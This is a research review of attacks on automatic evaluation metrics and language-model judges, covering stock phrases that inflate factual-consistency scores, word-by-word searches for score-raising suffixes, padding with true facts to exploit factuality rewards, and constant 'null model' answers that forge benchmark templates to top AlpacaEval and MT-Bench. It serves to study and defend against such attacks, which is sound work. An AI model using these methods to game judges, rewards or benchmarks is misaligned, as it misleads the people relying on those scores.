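- UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are language models trained to judge whether a source supports a text. (UniEval also rates other qualities, such as fluency.)
- ChatGPT-DA prompts a general-purpose model, GPT-4o-mini, to rate consistency.

Most of these metrics work sentence by sentence, for good reason. When Laban and colleagues gave an inference model a whole document and a three-sentence summary, it put the probability that the summary followed at 0.91, although the document did not support the last sentence. Their simplest method, SummaC-ZS, instead finds the strongest support for each summary sentence and averages the results:

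score = (1/n) × Σ max P(summary sentence j follows from source sentence i),

where n is the number of summary sentences, the maximum is over all source sentences i, and the sum is over all summary sentences j. In the same example, the three sentences score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, for an average of 0.67. SummaC-Conv replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that considers all the probabilities for a sentence, but it still averages over sentences. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, do the same when UniEval rates consistency.

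MiniCheck checks one sentence at a time. According to *MiniCheck* (2024), its developers used GPT-4 to create training data. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported the fact only when combined. It then wrote one document containing all the pairs, and other documents that each left out one sentence. Leaving out a sentence usually made the claim unsupported. The best of the resulting models matched GPT-4's accuracy on human-labelled errors from ten datasets, at one four-hundredth of the cost.

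### Surface features and harmless edits

Ramprasad and Wallace suspected that factual-consistency metrics rely on superficial features. They trained a simple classifier to predict consistency from features such as how many of the summary's words don't appear in the source and how many names the two share. They called summaries easy if these features were enough to classify them, and hard if they weren't. All the metrics did substantially worse on the hard ones.

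This result fits their suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the hard summaries may also be difficult for careful readers. Most metrics also gave lower scores to summaries with more words that weren't in the source, but a summary that copies its source has fewer chances to introduce an error.

Edits to the same summary provide better evidence. Ramprasad and Wallace had GPT-4 rewrite summaries in eight ways that should leave the facts intact, such as paraphrasing, reordering sentences, or adding an irrelevant sentence from the source. They compared the resulting score changes with those from correcting factual errors. Some metrics responded more to the harmless edits than to the corrections, and SummaC-Conv's scores didn't rise after corrections. GPT-4 may have introduced errors while rewriting, though Ramprasad and Wallace think this was rare.

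Later studies found similar problems. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five recent metrics on 11 datasets and found that they often gave conflicting results and were biased against heavily paraphrased text. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, repeated the harmless edits on summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply when they paraphrased or shortened summaries of court judgments. Scores from a newer seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck model changed very little, except when an edit rephrased a statement using a negation.

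MiniCheck's stability may be less impressive than it looks. Its average score for the original, expert-written summaries of the stories was between 0.11 and 0.19, depending on how much of the surrounding text it was given, so the score had little room to fall. Mujahid and colleagues also checked the edits with an inference model instead of human readers, so they can't be certain that every edit preserved the facts.

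### Finding and testing the phrases

If metrics respond to surface features, a phrase with no content but the right features should raise a score. To find one, Ramprasad and Wallace took the top-scoring fifth of summaries for each metric and looked for two-word sequences strongly associated with them. The 100 strongest sequences across all metrics included "the document" and "document discusses", which they combined into "the document discusses".

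They also wrote a sentence that just asserts consistency, worded slightly differently for each metric. For AlignScore, it was "The summary entails the information the document discusses." They tested each phrase both alone in place of the summary and added to the end of it, which made four conditions.

On their own, the empty phrases scored more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding them to the summaries raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting factual errors did. Ramprasad and Wallace did not identify QuestEval or ChatGPT-DA as easy to game.

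These are some of the most striking examples. The last column shows the average of the summary's score and the phrase's score, for comparison with the combined text's score.

| Metric | Original summary | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Combined | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 147 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition. | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
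| UniEval | Byte Pair Encoding offers benefits in terms of confidentiality | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | The PlayStation 4 was released in the UK on November 29, 2013 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| MiniCheck | Water exhibits a phenomenon known as "structural memory." | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The phrase in the MiniCheck example, "The document discusses", isn't a complete sentence. MiniCheck may have given a score of 0.98 partly because its training examples were built around factual claims, so it had little chance to learn how to score text that makes none.

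Ramprasad and Wallace compared the scores of summaries by large models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, with those of summaries by smaller ones, such as Llama-7B and BART. Adding the phrases often raised scores by more than the difference between the two groups, especially on SummaC-Conv and the trained metrics. A developer could therefore gain more on a leaderboard by adding a stock phrase than by switching to a better model.

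### Whether the score should rise

The attack doesn't require anyone to rate the summaries. The phrase adds no facts and corrects none, so the summary can't have become more accurate. If t is the summary, e the added phrase and c the source, the attack succeeds when

M(c, t + e) > M(c, t), although H(c, t + e) ≤ H(c, t).

As in tests with planted errors, researchers only need to know the direction in which quality changed.

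One objection is that this depends on what the score means. If a metric measures the share of a summary's sentences that the source supports, adding a supported sentence should raise the score, even if the sentence is trivial. Suppose a summary has n sentences with an average score of s, and someone adds k sentences that each score a. The average rises by

k × (a − s) / (n + k).

In Laban and colleagues' example, adding one sentence that scores 0.99 would raise the summary's score from 0.67 to 0.75, and adding nine would raise it to 0.91, even though the unsupported sentence would still be there. The UniEval and MiniCheck scores in the table match the simple average, so averaging can fully explain the increases in those two metrics.

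The objection holds for a sentence copied from the source, which Ramprasad and Wallace accept is consistent, though they argue that it shouldn't raise a flawed summary's score above a corrected one's. But their phrases are not supported by the source. "The document discusses" contains no claim that a source could support, so it shouldn't count as a supported sentence. The sentence asserting consistency makes a claim about the summary, which the source never mentions, and that claim is false if the summary contains an error. A score of 0.98 or 0.99 for either phrase is therefore a mistake, however the metric combines its sentence scores.

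Averaging also doesn't explain the whole effect. In the SummaC-Conv and AlignScore examples, the combined text scored well above the average of its parts. This is particularly odd for SummaC-Conv, which is designed to average over sentences. One possible reason is that the software treated the summary and the phrase as a single sentence.

Using the lowest sentence score instead of the average would block this kind of attack on any metric that scores sentences separately, because adding a sentence can't raise the minimum. But a single false alarm would then give a long summary a low score. Ramprasad and Wallace instead recommend giving more weight to content that is central to the source, so empty phrases would have little influence.

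They also consider the objection that the metrics can't be expected to handle such phrases because no real summary would contain them. They reply that developers present these metrics as suitable for any pair of source and summary. The objection is also weaker for "the document discusses" than for Mu and Lim's strings of symbols, since the phrase's two-word sequences came from real summaries.

### The prompted model and its own knowledge

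ChatGPT-DA was the most robust metric in these tests. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025), which compared six kinds of metric on the output of 37 language models, also found that evaluation by language models, particularly GPT-4, worked best overall. However, Ramprasad and Wallace used fixed phrases and didn't search for ones that would fool GPT-4o-mini. Other researchers have fooled language-model judges with phrases optimized for that purpose.

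A prompted model may also recognize a statement as true and rate it as consistent even though the source doesn't support it. To test for this, Ramprasad and Wallace used claims from Wikipedia and false versions of them, and paired each false claim with a version of the article altered to support it. A consistency metric should rate the false claim above the true one when the source is the altered article, and below it when the source is the original.

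The model usually scored the supported claim higher than the one that was true but unsupported. However, the difference between the scores was significantly smaller with the altered articles. The model scored the unsupported claim higher in about 3 percent of cases with the altered articles, compared with 0.2 percent with the originals.

Ramprasad and Wallace conclude that the model probably relies more on its own knowledge than on the source. That conclusion is too strong for these results, because a model that mostly ignored the source would have preferred the true claim far more often. They also had the model rate summaries with and without the source, and the overall score distributions were similar. This is weak evidence too, since the distributions can match even if individual summaries get quite different scores. Still, even occasional errors of this kind matter for fiction, or for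 news that contradicts what the model learned in training.

### Padding with true facts

Metrics for longer answers have a related weakness. FActScore and VeriScore split an answer into claims and check each one against outside evidence. Factual precision is the fraction of claims that the evidence supports. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. The paper proposes counting only claims that are informative and not repeated.

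Training on factual precision can encourage padding. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a model trained only on precision gained 24.7 percentage points in precision, but some of its facts were less relevant, and its answers won only 43.5 percent of comparisons with the original model's. When training also rewarded relevance, precision still rose by 23.1 points, and the win rate reached 54.4 percent.

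*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) studied this reward along with four other training methods. The reward's main term is S/(1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. An answer with five supported claims out of ten gets 0.45, and adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises this to 0.71. In the paper's experiments, the reward did rise as answers included more true but irrelevant claims, because the relevance term was too weak to offset the gain.

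They then used a language model to filter out irrelevant claims and recalculated VeriScore's precision. For models that gave long answers, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general factual questions. The filter also changed how some models ranked. On the general questions, the model trained with this reward had slightly higher precision than the untrained one before filtering (0.624 against 0.618) and lower afterwards (0.471 against 0.491), though neither difference was statistically significant.

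Amatya and colleagues describe the irrelevant claims as reward hacking, but they show only that the reward can be exploited, not that their model learned to exploit it. About 36 percent of the biographies the model wrote contained irrelevant claims, the lowest share among the methods that produced long answers. Their training run was also only about a tenth as long as the original.

It is harder to judge whether a sentence is relevant than whether it is empty, because a fact may be useful to one reader and padding to another. When two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand, they agreed with the filter on 99 percent of the claims it kept but only 55 percent of those it removed. The drops in precision are therefore probably overstated. Ramprasad and Wallace avoided this problem by adding phrases that contain no facts.

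## Short phrases that raise the scores given by language-model judges

Ramprasad and Wallace tried only fixed phrases on a prompted language model. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, searched for a few words that would raise a judge's score when added to the end of any text. The idea came from earlier attacks on automatic exam graders, which students have a reason to cheat.

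### Attacks on exam graders

In *Fooling Automatic Short Answer Grading Systems* (2020), Filighera, Steuer and Rensing applied universal triggers, first developed for tasks such as labelling film reviews, to a program that grades short science answers. The program compares a student's answer with a reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or contradictory. The researchers searched for words that students could put in front of a wrong answer to have it marked correct.

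Even without any added words, the grader accepted 27.4 percent of the incorrect answers to questions that weren't in its training data. A two-word prefix raised this to 37.5 percent. On an exam with a 50 percent pass mark, a student who used the prefix would need to know only 20 percent of the answers, because the grader would accept 37.5 percent of the rest. Without the prefix, the student would need to know about 31 percent.

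The prefix came from a search on answers about electricity from a different dataset, so an attacker wouldn't need the grader's own training data. Prefixes also transferred to a second grader trained in the same way. One raised the share of wrong answers that this grader accepted from 27 to 50 percent, so someone who gave only wrong answers would pass on average. These results assume that wrong answers stay wrong when a prefix is added. Many of the best prefixes contained a negative word, which might correct a few answers, but probably fewer than one in ten.

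In *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Spoken Language Assessment Systems*, Raina, Gales and Knill (2020) attacked a grader that gives a score instead of a label. In one part of a business English test, candidates speak for up to a minute on a set topic. A speech recognizer transcribes the answer, and a neural network built on BERT scores the transcript from 0 to 6. The attack adds the same phrase to the end of every transcript, and candidates could in principle memorize this phrase and say it aloud.

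A six-word phrase raised the average score of 202 test speakers from 3.49 to 4.33, and a 20-word phrase raised it to about 5.7. Random words didn't help. With the six-word phrase, the share of scores within half a grade of the experts' scores fell from 59.9 to 27.2 percent. But the correlation with the experts fell only from 0.749 to 0.700, because the phrase raised most candidates' scores together. Correlation is the usual test of a metric, and it would hardly have revealed the attack. In a real exam, a few candidates who knew the phrase would overtake the others.

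Mu and Lim fooled three summarization metrics with symbols and sentence fragments, and claimed in 2022 that this was the first universal, targeted attack on a regression model for language. A regression model outputs a number instead of a category. Filighera and colleagues' attack doesn't contradict this claim, because their grader is a classifier. But Raina and colleagues' attack on the speech grader does, because they described grading as a regression task and searched for the one phrase that would raise scores most when used for every speaker.

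The claim could be true only under a narrow definition of "targeted". Mu and Lim required bad output to score above a threshold set by good summarizers, whereas the speech attack maximized the score without a threshold. In reviewing earlier work, they discuss the short-answer grader but not the speech grader, so they may not have known about it.

### Scoring one text or comparing two

A developer can use a language-model judge in two main ways. In absolute scoring, the prompt asks for a rating of a single text, for example from 1 to 5. The model assigns a probability P(k) to each possible rating k, which gives an expected score:

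score = Σ k × P(k), summed over k from 1 to 5.

If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 4 and 0.4 to a rating of 5, the score is 4.4.

In pairwise comparison, the prompt asks which of two texts is better. Judges often favour the first or second position regardless of content, so Raina, Liusie and Gales ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results:

p(i beats j) = ½ × [P(first wins, with i first) + P(second wins, with i second)].

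A text's score is its average probability of winning against the other texts. Ranking 16 summaries of an article this way takes 240 queries, while rating each one separately takes 16.

Both methods rank the texts, so an attack on either can be measured by how far it moves a text up the ranking. Suppose there are M articles with N summaries each. The attacker adds the phrase δ to one summary at a time, leaves the others alone, and records that summary's new rank. The goal is to minimize

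average rank(δ) = (1/NM) × Σ rank(m, n, δ), summed over every article m and summary n.

An average rank of 1 means the summary or reply with the phrase always ranks first. If the phrase has no effect, the average is 8.5 for 16 summaries and 3.5 for six dialogue replies.

As with Ramprasad and Wallace's empty phrases, nobody has to rate the texts, because a few stray words can't make a summary better.

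### Building a phrase word by word

An attacker may not know which model the judge uses, or may not be able to query it often. Raina, Liusie and Gales therefore searched for phrases using a surrogate, a model the attacker controls, in place of the real judge. Their surrogate was Flan-T5-XL, which has three billion parameters.

The search is greedy, meaning it chooses one word at a time and never revises earlier choices. It tries each word from an English word list at the end of the sample texts and keeps the one that gives the highest average score. It then repeats this for each next word, up to four words. The search maximizes the score rather than the average rank because calculating the average rank for every trial phrase would have required too much computation.

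With a list of 20,000 words, this greedy search would test 80,000 phrases, whereas testing every possible four-word phrase would require 1.6 × 10^17 tests. But it can miss words that only work in combination. The speech attack reduced the computation further by first using a simpler grader to pick out the 100 most promising words.

The search used only 40 summaries from SummEval, a collection of news summaries, and 24 replies from TopicalChat, a collection of conversations. Raina, Liusie and Gales then tested the phrases on other articles and conversations from the same collections. They also tried to improve the phrases with a gradient-based method from research on jailbreaks, attacks that get a chatbot to comply with harmful requests. The method made the phrases for absolute scoring less effective, and the average rank on SummEval went from 1.03 to 2.42.

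### Absolute scores rose far more than win rates

The phrases for absolute scoring were mostly strings of unusual words of praise, with no grammar connecting them. These are the results on the surrogate when it judged overall quality:

| Judging method | Dataset | No phrase | Four-word phrase | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 | SummEval | 3.73 | 4.74 | 8.5 → 1.03 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | TopicalChat | 2.93 | 4.63 | 3.5 → 1.07 |
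| Win probability | SummEval | 50.0% | 51.3% | 8.5 → 7.96 |
| Win probability | TopicalChat | 50.0% | 53.9% | 3.5 → 3.16 |

Short phrases could move almost any text to first place when the judge used absolute scoring, but they barely helped when it compared texts in pairs. The largest pairwise gain was in judging the factual consistency of summaries, where the win probability rose to 57.1 percent.

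A rise of a few tenths of a point was usually enough to reach first place on SummEval, because the 16 summarization systems had average scores between 3.61 and 3.79 before the attack. When Flan-T5 scored summaries one by one, its scores also correlated poorly with human ratings, at 0.25 compared with 0.55 for pairwise comparison.

The TopicalChat results suggest that pairwise comparison did not resist the attack because of greater accuracy. The two methods were about equally accurate there, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.39, but the attack worked on the other method and not on pairwise comparison.

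Raina and colleagues explain the gap by noting that, in absolute scoring, the search only has to find some odd kind of input that the model happens to associate with high scores. In a comparison, the model also receives a normal text, so the phrase has to work against whatever that text is.

They also considered a second explanation, based on the two orders of presentation. The phrase has to make the model more likely to answer "A" when the attacked text comes first, and less likely to when it comes second. A phrase that always pushes the model towards the same answer would help the attack in one order and hurt it in the other.

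To test this, they ran new searches with the attacked text always in the same position. If the conflict between the two orders were the main obstacle, these attacks should have worked much better. The best phrase for first position raised the win probability from 41.5 to 50.0 percent, and the best one for second position raised it from 58.5 to 62.6 percent. The best average rank was 6.17, compared with 1.03 under absolute scoring. The second explanation therefore accounts for little of the gap, and the first remains untested.

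Raina, Liusie and Gales recommend pairwise comparison as a defence, although it takes more computation. The advice is reasonable against this kind of attack, but a greedy search that finds no effective phrase doesn't prove that none exists. Other attacks have since succeeded against pairwise judges, including one that gives the same answer to every question.

### Uneven transfer to other judges

Raina, Liusie and Gales next tried the phrases for absolute scoring on three other judges. The table shows the average scores for overall quality with no phrase and with the four-word phrase:

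| Judge | SummEval | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.74 → 4.44 | 2.32 → 3.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.92 → 1.83 | 1.57 → 1.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.76 → 3.52 | 2.57 → 2.36 |

Only Llama 2 was clearly vulnerable. Its score of 3.09 on TopicalChat looks modest but was enough for an average rank of 1.09. Half the scores in the table fell, perhaps because the judges penalized the stray words as mistakes.

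The length of the phrase also affected scores. The first three words of the TopicalChat phrase raised GPT-3.5's average score from 2.57 to 3.61, but adding the fourth lowered it to 2.36. Raina, Liusie and Gales suggest that longer phrases become too closely fitted to the surrogate. An attacker who can't query the real judge couldn't tell how many words to use.

The phrases transferred better when the judges rated how well a reply continued the conversation. Mistral's average score on this criterion rose from 2.01 to 3.27. The published scores for GPT-3.5 also show a large rise, but they are identical to those for Flan-T5, so at least one set must be wrong. For overall quality, the highest average was 4.44, which does not support the claim in the paper's abstract that transferred phrases produce maximum scores whatever the text.

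The same search had little success against UniEval, whose overall scores fell from 0.80 to 0.73. Only its fluency scores rose noticeably, from 0.74 to 0.77. Yet He and colleagues had already fooled UniEval with a text that merely claimed to be a good summary. A word-by-word search can easily miss a complete sentence like that, so a failed search is weak evidence that a metric is robust.

### Detecting the phrases

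Strings of unrelated words are unnatural, so they should have high perplexity. Raina, Liusie and Gales calculated each text's perplexity with Mistral 7B and flagged texts above a threshold. They measured the detector's success by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that contained an attack phrase) and recall (the share of attacked texts that it flagged).

The best F1 scores for detecting the different phrases ranged from about 0.70 to 0.82, which the researchers describe as fairly effective. However, half of the test texts contained a phrase, so a detector that flagged every text would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The weakest result, for a two-word phrase on SummEval, is hardly better. Its precision of 0.539 and recall of 0.988 imply that the detector also flagged about 85 percent of the normal summaries.

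Even the best result would cause problems in practice, because the detector flagged about 23 percent of normal texts (precision 0.785, recall 0.851). If one text in 100 contained an attack phrase, only about 4 percent of the flagged texts would be real attacks.

For the speech grader, a false alarm could mean rejecting an honest candidate, so Raina and colleagues evaluated detection methods with a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. Perplexity did reasonably well, but the best method, which scored 0.8, compared the neural grader's score with that of an older grader based on hand-designed features. The six-word phrase raised the older grader's average score by only 0.14, so a large gap between the two scores suggested an attack.

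They then assumed that the attacker knew about the detector. They searched again for six-word phrases, accepting only those that kept the gap between the graders below the threshold. The average score still rose to 4.15, compared with 4.33 for the unrestricted phrase. Phrases designed to evade the perplexity check reached 4.22. Detection reduced the benefit of the attack in these tests but left most of it in place.

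### Why rewriting the input suits a judge badly

Some defences against jailbreaks paraphrase the user's message before it reaches the chatbot, or make several slightly altered copies and combine the responses. An optimized string of words often stops working when its wording changes. Paraphrasing does little harm to the chatbot's answers, because a paraphrased question usually has the same answer.

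Defences that paraphrase or randomly alter a text before scoring change the wording that the judge has to assess. If a paraphrase corrects the grammar of a clumsy summary, the judge scores the paraphrasing program's fluency instead of the original writer's. Random changes can lower the score of a well-written summary. Raina and colleagues therefore consider these defences inappropriate for judges. Word-substitution attacks on translation metrics had the same problem, because they also changed the wording being assessed.

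The objection is weaker if the judge assesses only factual accuracy, since a faithful paraphrase keeps the facts. But harmless paraphrases also changed the scores from several factual-consistency metrics, so the judge's scores could still shift.

### Attacks on judges since 2024

The judges in these experiments are older and smaller than those in use in late 2026, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current models. Later studies cover more attacks and more kinds of judge.

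RobustJudge, a testing framework from 2025, compared 15 attacks and seven defences on 12 models. Judges remained vulnerable to several of the attacks. One of the more effective was PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the attack in response to feedback, much as in AdvEval. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that the strongest optimized attacks in the RobustJudge comparison could make judges classify every harmful output as safe.

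Robustness also depended heavily on the model and on the wording of the judge's prompt, so a result for one prompt may not hold for another. The two defences that worked comparatively well were using a language model to detect attacks and retokenization, which splits the text into different tokens before the judge processes it. Retokenization keeps the words the same, so it avoids the main drawback of paraphrasing.

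*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on the security of language-model judges. It covers 45 works selected from 863, including the study by Raina, Liusie and Gales and a 2024 attack that hides instructions in a response so that the judge selects it over the alternatives. The attack is another sign that having a judge choose between answers does not by itself prevent manipulation. The survey probably misses some recent work because it included preprints only if at least one author had more than 5,000 citations.

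The survey separates attacks on judges from attacks that use judges as a tool, as AdvEval does.

Judges that assess images have similar weaknesses. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, made tiny changes to the pixels of an image to raise its score for quality or safety. They assumed that the attacker controls the image but not the judge's prompt, and they tested three types of judge:

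- judges that use the model's probability of answering "yes" to one question, such as whether the image matches a description
- judges that ask many detailed questions and combine the answers
- judges that the prompt asks directly for a rating.

An attack designed for one of the three types of judge may fail on the others because they calculate scores so differently. To attack all three, Wang and colleagues made the model more likely to answer "yes" to simple questions about what the image contains. They also pushed the model's internal representation of the image towards those of high-scoring images. These changes raised scores for all three types.

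The claim that an attack preserves the true label is much easier to defend for images than for text. An image attack of this kind limits how far each pixel can change, so the altered image looks the same to a person and its true quality should hardly differ. In a summary, a reader can see any word the attacker changes.

### When a judge's errors count as successful attacks

Researchers also use judges to determine whether attacks on other models have worked. In research on jailbreaks, a judge typically labels the chatbot's answer as harmful or harmless. If it labels a harmless answer as harmful, the researchers count a failed attack as a success.

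*A Coin Flip for Safety*, published in March 2026 and later presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports five attacks on four open models that produced 6,642 answers an automatic judge labelled harmful. People considered only about 22 percent of them harmful. On a balanced sample of these answers, four other safety judges were right little more than half the time.

The near-chance accuracy was measured on difficult cases, all of which the first judge had already labelled harmful. It doesn't imply similar accuracy on ordinary refusals, which are much easier to recognize. But the answers labelled harmful are the ones that determine an attack's reported success rate.

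The distortion was especially large for the Best-of-N attack, which makes random changes to a harmful request, sends up to 10,000 versions to the chatbot, and keeps the answer that the judge model scores as most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, then 10,000 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one false alarm, even if the chatbot never gives a harmful answer. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before correction and the lowest afterwards.

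The correction multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's precision. If a judge marks the attack as successful on 90 percent of requests, but only 20 percent of the answers it flags are harmful, the corrected rate is 18 percent. This is an estimate, because one request can have several flagged answers, and the attack succeeds if any of them is harmful.

Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. Each judge also did much worse than normal on answers that all the others had misjudged.

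*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several answers flagged as harmful for each request instead of stopping at the first. This makes it more likely that at least one is harmful, but someone still has to find out which. If the judge keeps making the same mistake, it will flag many similar harmless answers, so the extra answers help less than they would if its errors were independent.

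## A constant answer that wins on language-model benchmarks

Language-model judges also rank chatbots on public leaderboards, where a high position is valuable publicity. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a program could reach the top without answering any questions. They built "null models", which return the same text whatever the question. People do not need to rate these answers to show that they are bad, because no single text can be a good reply to hundreds of different requests. The same is true of the strings of symbols that Mu and Lim used as summaries.

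### The three benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues attacked three benchmarks, using a November 2023 version of GPT-4 (GPT-4-1106-Preview) as the judge for each:

| Benchmark | Questions | The judge's task | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | choose the better of two answers | GPT-4-1106-Preview |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 500 | decide which answer is better, and by how much | GPT-4-0314 |
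| MT-Bench | 80 | score one answer from 1 to 10 | none |

All three are cheap substitutes for human votes. They are usually compared with Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. Arena-Hard-Auto takes some of its questions from there. According to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, a language model helps select the challenging ones. A full AlpacaEval run costs under $10 and takes under three minutes, according to Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, a copy of the benchmark's documentation.

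AlpacaEval's basic result is a win rate, the judge's average probability of preferring the chatbot's answer to the opponent's. Judges tend to favour long answers, which makes the win rate easy to manipulate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4-1106-Preview with its own standard answers. Its win rate was 22.9 percent when asked for concise answers and 64.3 percent when asked for detailed ones.

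To correct for this, they fit a regression to the judge's preferences:

probability of winning = logistic(model + length + question),

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The first term is the chatbot's overall advantage over the opponent, and the last allows for some questions being harder than others. The length term is

φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference).

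The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects this chatbot's results. Because the tanh function levels off, each further increase in length matters less. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the 805 questions gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the chatbot would win if both answers were equally long.

With this correction, the range for concise and detailed answers narrowed to between 41.9 and 51.6 percent. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, based on 38 chatbots. Dubois and colleagues also anticipated that a developer could cheat by shortening answers to questions the chatbot handles badly, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length. They discouraged this by penalizing large values of φ.

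### From persuasion to a forged template

Zheng and colleagues assumed that the attacker could submit text to the judge but could not inspect its parameters or see the test questions. The attacker knew the evaluation template, the fixed prompt into which a benchmark inserts each question and its answers.

The researchers first had ChatGPT write persuasive texts, such as claims that the response met every criterion and deserved a high rating. These texts won less than 1 percent of the time on AlpacaEval.

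The next text exploited the template, which marks the start and end of each answer with ordinary characters that an answer can also contain. The null model's text appears to end early and then continues with what looks like more of the template, including new answers and a new question that calls for no reply.

AlpacaEval presents the two answers in random order, so the text has to work in both positions. If it comes second, the judge sees two empty forged answers. GPT-4 tends to choose the first of two equal answers, and the forgery labels that one as the null model's. If the text comes first, the opponent's real answer follows the forged question and seems to disobey the request for silence.

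Finally, the researchers used random search to find a string of tokens to put in front of this text. Each step replaces one randomly chosen token with another and keeps the change unless it makes the total loss worse. For a single question, the loss is

−log P(the judge chooses the null model).

The total covers a few practice questions from a public collection that shares no questions with AlpacaEval. Ten questions and 384 steps were enough for AlpacaEval, and four questions and 64 steps for MT-Bench.

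The table compares the results with the leaderboards as they stood before October 2024:

| Entry | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best verified real model | 57.5% | 51.3% | 82.6% | 8.96 |
| Best unverified community entry | 78.5% | 77.6% | – | – |
| Null model, forged template | 76.8% | 59.5% | 67.2% | 7.75 |
| Null model, forged template and prefix | 86.5% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 9.55 |

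The final version beat every real model on AlpacaEval's main measure and on MT-Bench. On Arena-Hard-Auto, its lead of 0.4 points is well within the margin of error, so it tied for first place. It did so even though the benchmark's template instructs the judge to write its own answer to the question before assessing the others.

The length correction raised the win rate of the version without a prefix from 59.5 to 76.8 percent, as if its short answer had been at a disadvantage. If all questions were alike, this would mean that the regression's estimated length term was about −0.8. The null model's text never changes length, so this estimate can only have come from the model's results against opposing answers of different lengths. The penalty on φ was evidently too weak to prevent this.

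### Judging the wrong text

Most successful attacks on metrics produce a wrong score for the submitted text. BERTScore, for example, scores a lone full stop too highly against the reference. The forged template instead makes the judge assess the wrong question and answers. Its verdict may even be sensible for the forged case, since an empty answer does follow an instruction to write nothing. Even a judge that rated quality perfectly would make this mistake if it couldn't detect where the submitted answer ended.

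This attack doesn't work on ROUGE because ROUGE receives the candidate and the reference as separate inputs. In the notation M(c, t, r), changing the candidate t can change how many words it shares with the reference r, but it can't change c or r. A language-model judge receives the question and the answers joined into one text, so t can also change which text the judge treats as c and r.

Trained metrics, not only prompted language models, can have this weakness if they join their inputs into a single text. For example, when a small translation model learned to write every translation twice, MetricX treated the second copy as the reference.

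Zheng and colleagues repeated the AlpacaEval attack with two open models, Llama 3 8B and 70B, as judges:

| Judge | Forged template only | With prefix | With prefix tuned on the test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.9% | 95.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.4% | 95.1% | 99.4% |

These are length-controlled win rates. The prefixes came from a much longer search of 8,192 steps. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the forged template alone did little because the Llama models are worse than GPT-4 at following instructions, including the attacker's. They add that larger models may be more susceptible. The evidence for this is weak because the larger Llama had the lower win rate, although the forged template made it more likely to choose the null model in one of the two positions.

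It is also unclear from the win rate what went wrong in the Llama judges. The prefix may have made the forgery more convincing, or it may have been a string that these models favour for no good reason, like the phrases found by earlier word-by-word searches.

Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem. On AlpacaEval's human-rated examples, Llama 3 70B agreed with the majority of raters 68.8 percent of the time and GPT-4 69.2 percent, compared with 65.7 percent for a single human rater.

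### Why comparing two answers did not help

Raina, Liusie and Gales found pairwise comparison much harder to attack than absolute scoring, yet the constant answer wins on three benchmarks, two of them pairwise. Their attack phrases failed in comparisons even against the model used to find them, so knowledge of the judge doesn't explain the difference.

The attacks differ mainly in what the attacker could write. Four words at the end of a real summary are too few to imitate a template, so the judge still had two recognizable texts to compare. The forged template replaces that comparison with one the attacker wrote.

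Zheng and colleagues also found that a string of tokens optimized without a forged template was ineffective against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, which supports this explanation. Pairwise comparison seems to resist odd strings better, but only while the judge can tell the two answers apart. The MT-Bench result shows that scoring one answer at a time doesn't protect against forgery either.

### Defences against the forged template

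One possible defence is to keep the exact template secret. To test this, Zheng and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite AlpacaEval's template in four ways, optimized a prefix on the rewritten versions, and then attacked the official one. The null model still had a length-controlled win rate of 92.1 percent. However, the judge was Llama 3 8B, on which the forgery had little effect without a prefix. So the test doesn't show whether a secret template would protect GPT-4, where the forgery accounted for most of the attack's effect.

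They also tried a filter that calculated GPT-2 perplexity over 32-token windows and rejected texts above the highest value found in GPT-4's own answers. The forged template without a prefix passed, probably because most of it is ordinary English and formatting. Such filters had already raised many false alarms when used to detect short attack phrases.

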